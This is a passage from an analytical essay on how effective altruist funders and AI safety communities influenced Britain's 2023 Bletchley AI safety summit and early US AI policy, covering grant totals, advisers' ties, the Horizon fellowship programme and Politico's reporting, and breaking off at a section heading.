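Britain and the United States each produced about 35 AI safety papers per million people, Germany about 31, Canada 36 and Australia 44. Britain has well over twice as many effective altruists per person as Germany but produced only slightly more safety papers per person. A rival explanation is that strong universities led governments to worry. If general expertise in AI safety were enough, Germany should have been nearly as likely as Britain to act early.

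However, ETO defines safety research broadly. *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that ETO's staff trained a machine-learning model to find papers on anything commonly linked to AI safety or security, and that the model makes mistakes. A paper on protecting an image classifier from tampering could qualify even if its authors had never thought about loss of control. The data leave out work published only in Chinese. An earlier edition attributed 30% of about 45,000 papers from 2018 to 2023 to the United States, or roughly 13,500. The newer edition counts only 11,829 American papers, even though it drops only 2018 and adds 2024, a busy year. The method or the underlying data must have changed, so small differences between countries are not very reliable.

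### The donors and where their money goes

A few rich people have paid for much of this. The largest donor, Moskovitz and Tuna's Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), spent about $400 million on AI safety in 2025 in 226 grants, and planned to spend about $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises other donors, directed about $60 million in 2025. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune at Skype, gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to JuanGarcia's *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), that fund allocated $34.33 million in 2025, 86% of it to AI. Grants from another non-profit, Macroscopic Ventures, total around $30 million, according to the EA Forum.

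Together these four funders gave roughly $520 million in 2025, though some money may be counted twice because funders give to one another. By contrast, *Historical EA funding data* (2025) describes a fall in effective altruists' total giving across all causes since 2022, when Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed. It also suggests that AI and other longtermist causes were drawing money away from global health. Its figures for 2025 are rough.

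Grant totals also exclude money that donors invest in companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, and Macroscopic Ventures bought shares in two of the company's first funding rounds. An investor expects a return and may get a say in the business, so this money doesn't belong in a total of charitable giving. But it ties the donors' wealth to the industry they worry about. If their shares have risen in value as the company has grown, some of the recent rise in giving may come from the AI boom.

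No published database divides these grants cleanly by country. The figures that do exist for British institutes are fragments:

- Open Philanthropy's two large grants to the Future of Humanity Institute, in 2017 and 2018, came to about £15 million.
- In one round of grants, Tallinn gave $1,083,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. That was almost as much as the $1,146,000 he gave to the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco.
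- Macroscopic Ventures has funded the Center on Long-Term Risk, also in London.

Even a careful attempt to assign each grant in the databases to a country would mislead. Tallinn's money for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience went through another charity, Founders Pledge, and several American projects also received theirs through intermediaries. Some recipients have staff in two or three countries, and a grant to a training programme in Berkeley may pay for a researcher who later works in London. The incomplete records do show that British institutes were getting substantial money from abroad years before the Bletchley summit. They also suggest that Britain's share was modest. Even if the Future of Humanity Institute's two grants had gone entirely to AI, they would amount to only about 4% of the half-billion dollars that one critic has traced to effective altruist funders by the end of 2023.

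### Nirit Weiss-Blatt's billion dollars

The critic Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, has spent years mapping the organisations that warn of human extinction from AI. Her best-known claim is that a small circle of donors has put more than $1 billion into the subject. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, used the figure as evidence of a coordinated campaign.

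Weiss-Blatt's first total, published in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* in December 2023, was smaller, at half a billion dollars in funding since 2014. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy, and the rest came from Tallinn's fund, Bankman-Fried's Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools money from many effective altruists. She used public grant databases and left out work on bias, privacy, jobs and similar problems. The figure is plausible, since AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts Open Philanthropy's support for AI safety research at $336 million, about two-thirds of her first total, although the two counts may not cover the same years.

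She reached the billion by including $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. In a post on X, preserved in a collection of bookmarks called *Test Information Space*, she explained that two summaries of the public data had left this money out and come to $500 million and $883 million. Adding it gives about $1.17 billion or $1.55 billion, so the institute's money makes up 57% of the lower total and 43% of the higher one.

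This addition is the weakest part of the calculation. The $665 million came almost entirely from one gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 by Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum. It is the amount the institute received, while the grant databases record what funders paid out. Any of the money the institute still held in 2023 had not yet paid for campaigns, though an endowment can fund them for many years. If the institute passes some of it on to other groups, a later count of those groups' income would include the same dollars again.

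By the end of 2025, though, the total had passed $1 billion even without Buterin's gift. Grants up to 2023 came to half a billion dollars, and the four funders gave about $520 million more in 2025, with 2024 not counted. Weiss-Blatt's figure is therefore about right as a running total today, but it is roughly twice the amount of the grants that could have influenced the two governments in 2023. Those grants averaged $50 million a year over ten years.

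The total does not establish her larger claim that this is a "top down" movement. The money went to hundreds of separate bodies, including university laboratories. Matthew Adelstein, a student who supports effective altruism and writes about it, told Roytburg that the reality was "more fragmented and less sinister". Shared donors do not by themselves make a coordinated campaign, but they do make it more likely that different institutes will study the same risks and recommend similar remedies, because a funder with firm views can choose among applicants without giving anyone instructions.

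### From numbers to influence

The figures for members and money support different conclusions depending on which are used. The United States and Britain rank first and second in total members, as the theory of community influence would predict, but per capita they rank below the Netherlands and Estonia. Either measure is defensible. A minister needs only a few advisers, so the total number of capable people near the capital may matter more, and that would favour London and Washington, with about 140 and 80 respondents. But choosing the measure after seeing which governments acted would make the theory too easy to confirm. A supporter of the theory who prefers total numbers should also expect Germany, which ranks third, to have moved before most other countries.

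Membership is a crude measure of access to government. Even among highly engaged respondents to the EA Survey, only about one in eight was pursuing a career in government or policy. The rest were doing research, earning money to give away, running organisations or still studying. Respondents also all count equally in the survey, though one well-placed civil servant could matter more than a hundred students.

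Grants are also an unreliable measure of influence on governments. Tallinn's million dollars for a London think tank paid for people whose job is to advise governments. The same amount spent on studying the inner workings of neural networks might do more to make AI safe without any official hearing about it. Donors also like to support groups that already have officials' attention, so an institute may receive a large grant because a minister consults it. Finding both a grant and influence in the records therefore doesn't show that the grant came first.

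## How Britain came to hold the Bletchley summit

The steps that led the British government to host a summit on AI safety in November 2023 spanned more than five years. The way to judge the safety communities' part in them is to ask, at each step, whether ministers would have done the same without them.

### Access without results

By 2018 the communities had a foothold in Parliament. The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, made up of MPs and peers, began work in 2017 to counter short-term thinking in politics. Its funders included the Centre for Effective Altruism and Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund.

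Most parliamentarians had other concerns. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), describes committees that worried about biased algorithms, data protection and the power of a few large technology companies. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee reported that it had discussed superintelligent machines, but concluded that the real opportunities and risks of AI were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature".

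The peers had heard the argument and set it aside, so access to Parliament was not enough. The same committee suggested that Britain could bring countries together to discuss the ethical use of AI, and proposed a global summit in London by the end of 2019. That summit never took place. Still, the committee had officially put Britain forward as host five years before Bletchley, even though it did not share the communities' main fear.

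Boris Johnson raised the extreme risks in September 2019, two months after he became prime minister, when he asked the United Nations General Assembly whether AI would mean helpful robots caring for the old or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". His chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, had blogged about the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), which is based on dozens of mostly anonymous interviews, reports that Cummings wore an OpenAI T-shirt on his first day in Downing Street. Cummings may have contributed to the speech. But Johnson's joke about a film is weak evidence of what he believed, and Ritchie and colleagues note that no policy immediately followed.

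### The sentence in the 2021 strategy

In September 2021 the UK government published its *National AI Strategy*, a ten-year plan to make Britain an AI superpower. Most of it concerned growth, skills and research, but near the end the government said it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" AGI, meaning AGI whose goals differ from human ones. It also assigned the Office for AI, a small government unit, to coordinate work across departments to assess long-term AI safety.

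This counts as early attention, and it came fourteen months before ChatGPT, so the reaction to ChatGPT can't explain it. It is still unclear who added the sentence, since no official has publicly claimed responsibility for it. It could plausibly have got there by either of two routes.

One possible source of the strategy's passage on AGI is the safety communities. In June 2021 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that Tallinn later funded, published a report on extreme risks co-written by the effective altruist philosopher Toby Ord. Some effective altruists have since credited the report with the passage. In *Written evidence (RSK0033)*, Ord also urged Parliament to support new risk units inside government departments, whose subjects would include AI safety. *Concrete actionable policies relevant to AI safety*, a 2019 set of proposals by a member of the community, covered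 the danger of an uncontrollable superintelligence. When the strategy appeared, Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh, researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, called its attention to longer-term challenges "particularly pleasing" and offered their help. Their statement shows that they approved of the passage, but it isn't evidence that they wrote it.

The other route was through Cummings's recruits. In January 2020 he advertised for "weirdos and misfits" to work in Downing Street, and James Phillips, a neuroscientist, was one of those who joined. Phillips wrote in The Spectator's *Mind games* (2023) that his team often spoke to researchers at AI companies, and that some of them were frightened by systems they did not know how to control. Cummings left in November 2020, but Phillips kept raising the subject. According to Dunn, when Phillips warned a group of MPs in 2021 that somebody could build their own politics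 into an AI model, one of them asked him what AI was.

The wording suggests the communities' influence. In 2021 "non-aligned" was a specialist term, and most people who used it, whether at a think tank, at a company or in Downing Street, had picked it up from the communities' literature. A civil servant who had read only the Lords report would have been unlikely to use it. This step toward Bletchley is probably the one least likely to have happened without the communities.

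It also had little effect. Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh asked for money to back the promises, but ministers did not fund a body to study the danger until 2023. In a July 2022 policy paper, the government told regulators to focus on high-risk concerns "rather than hypothetical or low risks".

### March and April 2023: a light touch and a taskforce

In a white paper in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the government still preferred to regulate particular uses of AI through existing regulators. Ministers wrote that it would be "premature" to take specific action on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, presented this light-touch approach as one of the freedoms Britain had gained by leaving the European Union.

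That same month the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a six-month pause. Ó hÉigeartaigh signed it, as did Ian Hogarth, a British technology entrepreneur who would soon run the government's taskforce. Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, cited the letter in the Commons when he argued that companies should have to demonstrate that their systems were safe. A campaign from within the communities therefore helped him make his case, though he proposed a different remedy.

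The warnings that reached Downing Street came mainly from AI companies. Henry de Zoete arrived there in 2022, having worked with Cummings in government and on the campaign to leave the EU, and with Sam Altman in Silicon Valley. Dunn reports that de Zoete told Simon Case, the country's most senior civil servant, about a White House visit by executives from OpenAI and Anthropic. The executives had warned American officials that they did not fully understand what their own models were doing. De Zoete arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing. In early 2023 Altman met Rishi Sunak, by then prime minister, and played him a convincing fake of his own voice.

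Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, also met a minister, Alex Burghart, some time after ChatGPT's release. One former official told Dunn that the government had at first worried about chatbots launching nuclear weapons. Hinton shared that worry but was more concerned that a superintelligence could talk people into almost anything. No effective altruist was needed to arrange any of these meetings. The accounts of them rely on people's memories three years later, and the dates are imprecise.

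In April the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the team that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. Its stated purpose was to give Britain "sovereign capabilities" and encourage the wide use of safe and reliable models. Phillips later wrote that concern about the speed of progress had prompted the taskforce. That may be true of some of the people involved, but the announcement reads more like industrial policy with safety as a secondary aim. A government short of economic growth and proud of its vaccine programme could easily have set up the taskforce without prompting from the safety communities.

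### May 2023: three chief executives and one sentence

Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, according to *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement by the UK government and the companies. EM360Tech reported that he raised risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats". The joint statement described Britain as "well-placed to lead the international discussion" on safety measures.

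Six days later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) published a one-sentence warning that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. All three chief executives had signed it. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) confirms the 30 May date.

Accounts of the meeting conflict with this order of events. In TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), two people with knowledge of the meeting recall that Sunak surprised his visitors by asking why they had signed that warning, which had not yet been published. The organisers must have collected signatures beforehand, so Downing Street may have heard about it early. It is at least as likely that the two sources, speaking more than a year later, confused two separate memories. In either case, the public reaction to the extinction statement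 did not cause the conversation on 24 May, when the prime minister was already talking about existential threats.

It is also uncertain who first proposed the summit. In the magazine's version, Sunak invited the three men to an event that Britain was already planning, but Ritchie and colleagues write that the chief executives argued Britain could lead an international summit. Matt Clifford, an investor who became one of Sunak's two representatives for the event, gave evidence to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee a week after the summit. He dated the decision only as "in the summer" (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023).

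No account of the summit's origins credits an effective altruist or a think tank with the idea. The account that credits AI companies comes from researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which belongs to the AI safety communities. The researchers might have wanted some credit for these communities, but they also had a reason to play down the communities' influence, because they were writing after two years of accusations that their circle had captured the government.

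If the chief executives did persuade Sunak, the communities may still have influenced him indirectly, through their old ties to DeepMind and Anthropic. But the executives also had their own knowledge of the models and a commercial interest in having governments consult them. The British evidence does not show how much each of these influences mattered, so it supports only the conclusion that the communities' role in the meeting was indirect.

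### June 2023: the announcement

On 31 May, the day after the extinction statement, Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, still described the government as "keenly light touch". A week later Sunak announced the summit during a visit to Washington. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers at that moment as "in a state of panic" over the statement. Officials had presumably begun preparing before it appeared, since eight days is little time to arrange a prime minister's announcement at the White House. The statement, which came from an organisation that Open Philanthropy had funded, gave Sunak a respectable reason to talk about extinction in public. Without it, he might have presented the summit in milder language.

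On 12 June he told a technology conference in London that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning about the most extreme risks. He wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, and announced that the three companies would give the government early or priority access to their models. He had met the pioneers he cited, which may help explain why he invoked them, although a politician addressing an industry audience would naturally mention its founders.

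The same month, *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023) called for a national laboratory to work on the safe development of AI. The Tony Blair Institute published the report, and Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague put their names to it. Phillips had worked for Cummings. The proposal for a state body with expertise in advanced AI therefore had powerful backers outside the safety communities, and it fitted Cummings's long campaign to bring more scientists into government.

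Also in June, Sunak appointed Hogarth to lead the taskforce and turned it toward safety. Hogarth had recently written that "we are not powerless to slow down this race". This decision did more than any other that summer to turn a programme for adopting AI into one for examining its dangers. The communities' public campaign had helped to identify Hogarth as someone who shared their concern, although ministers could equally have known him as an investor and commentator on the AI industry.

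### July to October: preparing the agenda

Over the summer the government began using the word "frontier". Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and elsewhere had proposed "frontier AI regulation", meaning rules for the few most powerful models rather than for every use of AI. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft formed a Frontier Model Forum, and the Foundation Model Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce. This account comes from Ritchie and colleagues. One of them, Markus Anderljung, was the proposal's lead author, so they may overrate its importance. But the taskforce did change its name, and the idea suited a government that did not want to burden most AI companies.

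The Centre for Long-Term Resilience was also working close to the government. In August it and CETaS, a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, wrote *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (2023), a guide for British policymakers. It had earlier responded to a government review of computing power with the Centre for the Governance of AI and OpenAI, as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Joint response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* records. Joint submissions like this one make it difficult to separate the influence of safety think tanks from that of AI companies.

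Clifford gave MPs a practical reason for the summit's timing. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and he expected companies to spend ten to a hundred times as much on models due in 2024. Higher spending generally produced more capable models, but even the developers could not predict which abilities would emerge. He therefore saw the autumn of 2023 as a quiet period before a turbulent one. An investor could make this argument from spending figures alone, without any premise about the long-run future.

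He defined safety in terms of who has access to powerful capabilities and whether a system's actions match what its users intend. The summit's first day had separate sessions on misuse and loss of control. It also had sessions on unpredictable advances and on AI's effects on society, including bias and elections. When asked whether bias counted as a safety risk, Clifford said he thought it did.

In October Sunak pressed other governments to agree that AI could cause "catastrophic harm", as Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*. A week later, in a speech at the Royal Society, he warned of extinction and of humanity "losing control of AI completely" to a superintelligence, as Heale (2023) noted in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*. Sunak called these cases extreme and unlikely, and told people not to lose sleep over them.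 He also said Britain would not rush to regulate.

His officials were even more cautious. In a UK government paper on future risks from frontier AI, they described an ongoing debate over "whether or when" anybody would build AGI. They pointed out that even the best models made errors and would need better planning, memory and self-correction before they could act without human oversight.

A British summit on AI could well have taken place without the safety communities. The Lords had suggested one, the companies wanted to talk, and ChatGPT had made governments more interested in AI. But without those communities, loss of control would have been much less likely to get one of the first day's four sessions on risks. Officials starting from the Lords report would more likely have chosen bias, jobs and elections, with the security services adding misuse. The communities had spent years working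 out what losing control might mean and had developed a vocabulary for discussing it, which the companies were also using by 2023.

### The guests and the declaration

The argument over the guest list was mostly about China. Some Conservatives opposed inviting it, while Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean far less. China attended and signed the agreement. Clifford told MPs that the organisers had always planned for like-minded countries to discuss model testing separately, because Chinese and Western AI companies served different markets.

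*U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that delegates from 27 governments attended, along with Altman and Elon Musk. *OK, Doomer* (GZERO Media, 2023) adds Kamala Harris, then US vice president, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Future of Life Institute had places, as did the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which concentrate on present harms. This mix of guests suggests that no single movement had taken over the event, although the guest list doesn't show who set its terms.

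The declaration contains little about control. Its signatories agreed that substantial risks could come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They said that nobody fully understands what frontier models can do, which makes the models' behaviour hard to predict. They also accepted that the most significant capabilities could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not. Sunak had wanted the word "catastrophic" included. The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

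The Bletchley Declaration doesn't use the terms "extinction" or "superintelligence", and it also covers fairness, privacy and bias. The concern it expresses is much weaker than the fear associated with effective altruist and rationalist writers, as one would expect of a text that 28 countries could sign. But the governments jointly used the phrase "alignment with human intent", which is the language of AI safety research.

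Ministers from all the countries also commissioned a scientific report on AI risks, with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. Sunak announced that leading companies would let governments test new models for the most extreme risks before release, and he turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Clifford said that in the summer he would have been content just to get AI safety onto the international agenda.

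### The advisers and their ties

Much of the argument about British policy depends on who knew whom. The table lists the connections documented by Dunn, Ritchie and colleagues and by The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, and the grants described earlier.

| Person or group | Part in events | Ties to the safety communities | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matt Clifford | Sunak's representative for the summit | None documented | His firm's investors include two DeepMind co-founders; chair of a research agency that Cummings conceived |
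| Ian Hogarth | Led the taskforce from June 2023 | Signed the pause letter | Technology entrepreneur and investor |
| Henry de Zoete | Adviser in Downing Street | None documented before the summit | Worked with Cummings and with Altman |
| James Phillips | Adviser in Downing Street, then co-author of the Blair and Hague report | None documented | Recruited by Cummings |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Advice on extreme risks | Money from Tallinn; a joint report with Ord | Worked with the Alan Turing Institute |
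| Centre for the Governance of AI | Research on frontier regulation | Began in Oxford among the early institutes | Joint work with OpenAI |

The people closest to the prime minister had few visible ties to the effective altruist and rationalist communities. The groups with strong ties supplied ideas and papers from outside government. Cummings's former colleagues were involved in more of the steps leading to the summit than any effective altruist was, from the early conversations with company researchers to the briefing de Zoete arranged.

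A blank in the table is weak evidence of independence, because journalists can find a grant or a job but not the influence of a book or a friend. Later jobs are also weak evidence of earlier ties. The Spectator (2026) reports that De Zoete now works at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, but he may have grown closer to academic safety researchers because of the summit.

### The claim of capture

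In September 2023 Laurie Clarke reported in Politico on the influence of Silicon Valley "doomers" on Sunak's plans for AI. Other critics built on this reporting, including The Citizens, which blamed "a combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy" for the summit's focus on far-off catastrophe. Its findings appeared in Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*.

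They had real connections to report. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the taskforce's advisory board, had worked at OpenAI. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, he was working there, serving as a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, and sharing a house with its director, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky later advised the research centre that Christiano founded, which became one of the taskforce's partners. David Krueger, a researcher on the taskforce, had received five grants from funders linked to effective altruism. The amounts The Citizens list total $2.34 million. Byline Times describes this as money he "personally received", which is probably misleading, since grants of that size usually pay for a laboratory's students and equipment.

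These ties can't explain why Britain held a summit, because Sunak had announced it three months before the government named both men to the taskforce in September. The two men could have influenced the preparations and the testing that followed, and it was reasonable to ask how officials had chosen them. The department did not answer when Byline Times asked how the taskforce's conflict-of-interest rules worked in practice.

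There is also a less sinister explanation for the appointments. Very few people in 2023 knew how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and effective altruist donors had funded much of their field. A minister who wanted that expertise and had never heard of effective altruism would have appointed some of the same people. In that case the donors influenced the appointments by funding research for years, not by lobbying the prime minister privately.

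Two further parts of the charge are overstated. Bias and disinformation were on the agenda and in the declaration, although The Citizens wrote that present harms did "not really figure in the summit". Technology companies also wanted different things. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, complained that the focus on safety was "putting people off AI". OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were more welcoming, but even they refused British officials' request for the inner workings of their models, and the officials gave way.

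The accusation of capture also came from the right. Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) said that "the weirdos have captured Westminster", and attributed their rise to money from billionaires such as Moskovitz. Like the critics on the left, Spiked inferred power from funding without showing which decision the money had changed. Nobody has shown capture in the strict sense, where a group gets an institution to serve its interests instead of the public's. There is decent evidence for the milder claim that the communities supplied many of the concepts and some of the staff for a policy that others had decided to pursue.

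### DeepMind, Brexit and the prime minister

DeepMind is the most obvious rival explanation, but its presence, like that of the communities, can't explain why the government moved in 2023, because the company had been in London since 2010. Its sale to Google in 2014 drew little political attention, and the AI Now Institute found a single mention of the company in that year's parliamentary debates. DeepMind did give Britain a world-class AI company whose founder, Hassabis, could brief the prime minister in person, as he did in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. Once the government was alarmed, having such a company in the country made it easier to act and gave Sunak a stronger claim to be host.

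Leaving the European Union gave ministers a reason to want a separate British role, but it did not determine what that role should be, since in March they had used the same freedom to justify doing little. A summit on safety let Britain lead on AI without passing a law that might drive companies away. Dunn thinks Sunak had hardly any alternative, since Britain had no leading general-purpose models of its own and could only bring together the countries that did. These reasons explain why Britain held a summit much better than they explain why it chose loss of control as a topic.

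Sunak was "the driving force" behind the summit, according to *Business Appointment Application* (2025), the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' official review of a paid advisory post he took at Anthropic after leaving office. He had studied at Stanford and knew Silicon Valley. He was also an unpopular prime minister with an election approaching, and may well have wanted a memorable achievement, though no document can prove that motive. He said he would give his pay from Anthropic to charity. The committee found no suggestion that he had made decisions in office with the post in mind, and he had met the company only once in a small group, on 24 May 2023.

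Sunak's part is easier to establish than anyone else's, because the policy changed between March and June while the communities, DeepMind and Britain's position outside the EU stayed the same. He was already prime minister in March, so his character alone does not explain the change, but during those months he heard the companies' warnings directly. A different prime minister might have heard the same briefings and left the white paper as it was.

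## Washington's fellows, think tanks and the 2023 executive order

In Britain, the groups closest to effective altruism mostly offered ministers ideas from outside government. In Washington, the movement's largest donor, Open Philanthropy, also funded think tanks whose staff moved in and out of the White House, and paid the salaries of people working in Senate offices and federal agencies. This spending began in January 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT's release, so much of the network was in place when politicians became alarmed in 2023.

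### CSET and RAND

The first large grant was $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy to Georgetown University, to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank on technology and national security. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the research arm of the American intelligence agencies. Open Philanthropy said it considered him unusually attentive to the risks of new technologies, and that he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible. Much of his founding team had more conventional backgrounds in the CIA, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, though the director of strategy, Helen Toner, had worked at Open Philanthropy.

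The donor thought national security officials cared too much about having better technology than their rivals, and too little about accidents and arms races. It didn't name any law it wanted, and it listed as a risk of the grant that CSET might attract "premature regulatory attention" to AI. Four years later, people in the same network were asking Congress to license AI developers.

Matheny left CSET for the Biden White House in March 2021. Open Philanthropy had written that it would need to reconsider its support if he left, but it renewed the funding that year. The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, reported the renewal in *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*. *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, a record from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, lists the August 2021 grant as $38.92 million and mentions another that January, which may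 explain the difference. CSET had other donors, including the Hewlett Foundation, which gave $3 million for work on AI and cybersecurity, but nearly all its money came from Open Philanthropy.

After leaving the White House, Matheny became head of RAND, a much older think tank with long ties to the American military, and Open Philanthropy began giving there too. In April 2023 it gave $5.5 million for a policy training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* records a further $10.5 million that October. Both gifts, $16 million in total, were for work related to AI, to be spent at Matheny's discretion. Politico put a separate gift for biosecurity at $10 million, while Open Philanthropy put it at $14 million.

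Matheny also brought colleagues into government. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) draws on records released under freedom of information law. While in the White House, Matheny hired Ben Buchanan, a senior CSET researcher, to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, paid for his work. Buchanan became a leading architect of the limits on selling advanced chips to China. He told the newspaper that he followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

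### The Horizon fellows

In 2021 Open Philanthropy advertised placements in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks for people interested in the long-term effects of AI or biotechnology. It set aside nearly $2.9 million for the first class. Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who had helped launch CSET, ran the programme and soon turned it into a separate non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that the idea came from hiring at CSET, where many applicants understood AI well but were risky to employ because they had never worked in policy.

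Fellows get about ten weeks of part-time training and then talk to possible hosts until both sides agree on a match. Horizon then pays for one or two years of full-time work. In 2023 most fellows received $105,000 a year and recent graduates $70,000, far less than an AI company would offer. Zwetsloot wanted people who would later accept a government salary.

Open Philanthropy lists 15 fellows in the first class. Ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate, so fewer worked in Congress than the class's reputation suggests. Five of the 15 worked on biosecurity. According to the biographies Open Philanthropy published, at least three had worked at the safety communities' institutes, such as the Future of Humanity Institute. Others came from different traditions, including one who had researched algorithmic fairness and another who had been an organiser for Data for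 Black Lives.

### The law on outside salaries

Federal agencies can borrow staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The Office of Personnel Management explains the procedure in *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. An agency signs an agreement with a university, a state or local government or an eligible non-profit for up to two years, and may extend it by two more. The employee must have worked for the lending organisation for at least 90 days. The two sides negotiate the cost, and the agency may pay all, some or none of the salary. Federal conflict-of-interest law bars borrowed staff from taking part in matters in which their regular employer has a financial interest.

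Politico reported that the Act also lets non-profits pay fellows in Congress, but this appears to be a mistake. The definition of a federal agency in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* covers executive agencies and some bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress, but doesn't name senators' offices or committees.

The House Ethics Committee permits congressional fellowships that mainly educate the fellow and give no undue advantage to special interests. In the Senate, full-time fellows who stay more than 90 days must agree in writing to follow the chamber's code of conduct, according to the Senate Ethics Committee. Senate fellows also may not work on issues related to the interests of the company or industry that funds them, according to *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group.

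This rule is hard to apply to Horizon. Open Philanthropy makes grants and sells nothing, but its main funder had invested in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended Open Philanthropy's AI grants to RAND, also sat on Anthropic's board. Whether a fellow's work on AI law served a funder's "interest" therefore depends on whether the funder is taken to be Open Philanthropy or the people behind it.

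### Politico's October investigation

The network became a public controversy in October 2023, when *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) described it in Politico. A Horizon fellow worked for each of the three senators helping Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, lead on AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Richard Blumenthal, who was working on a plan to license AI companies, also had a Horizon fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Pentagon, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security, and on two congressional committees. Photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI that September showed at least two of the fellows there.

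Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the organisation had played no active part in selecting, training or placing fellows. He denied that money motivated its funders or grantees, and Moskovitz promised to redirect any return on his Anthropic investment to philanthropy. Zwetsloot said that Horizon pursued no policy goals, did not send fellows to particular offices and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. Bordelon had found an August 2022 document inviting candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, with a note that they need not hold any particular worldview. These statements are compatible, because a programme can avoid testing people's beliefs and still attract mostly applicants who already take the danger seriously.

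The Senate offices said they made their own decisions. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his office's fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Heinrich's said senior staff always supervised his office's fellow, and Young's said his office's fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. The fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee had worked largely on a law about semiconductors and research. Rounds's office did not reply.

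Bordelon has strong evidence that the fellows were there, but he did not trace any clause of a bill to one of them. That would be hard for any outsider, because congressional offices rarely reveal who wrote what. If Young's and the committee's accounts are accurate, a count of Horizon fellows overstates how many worked on AI law.

### Licensing in the Senate

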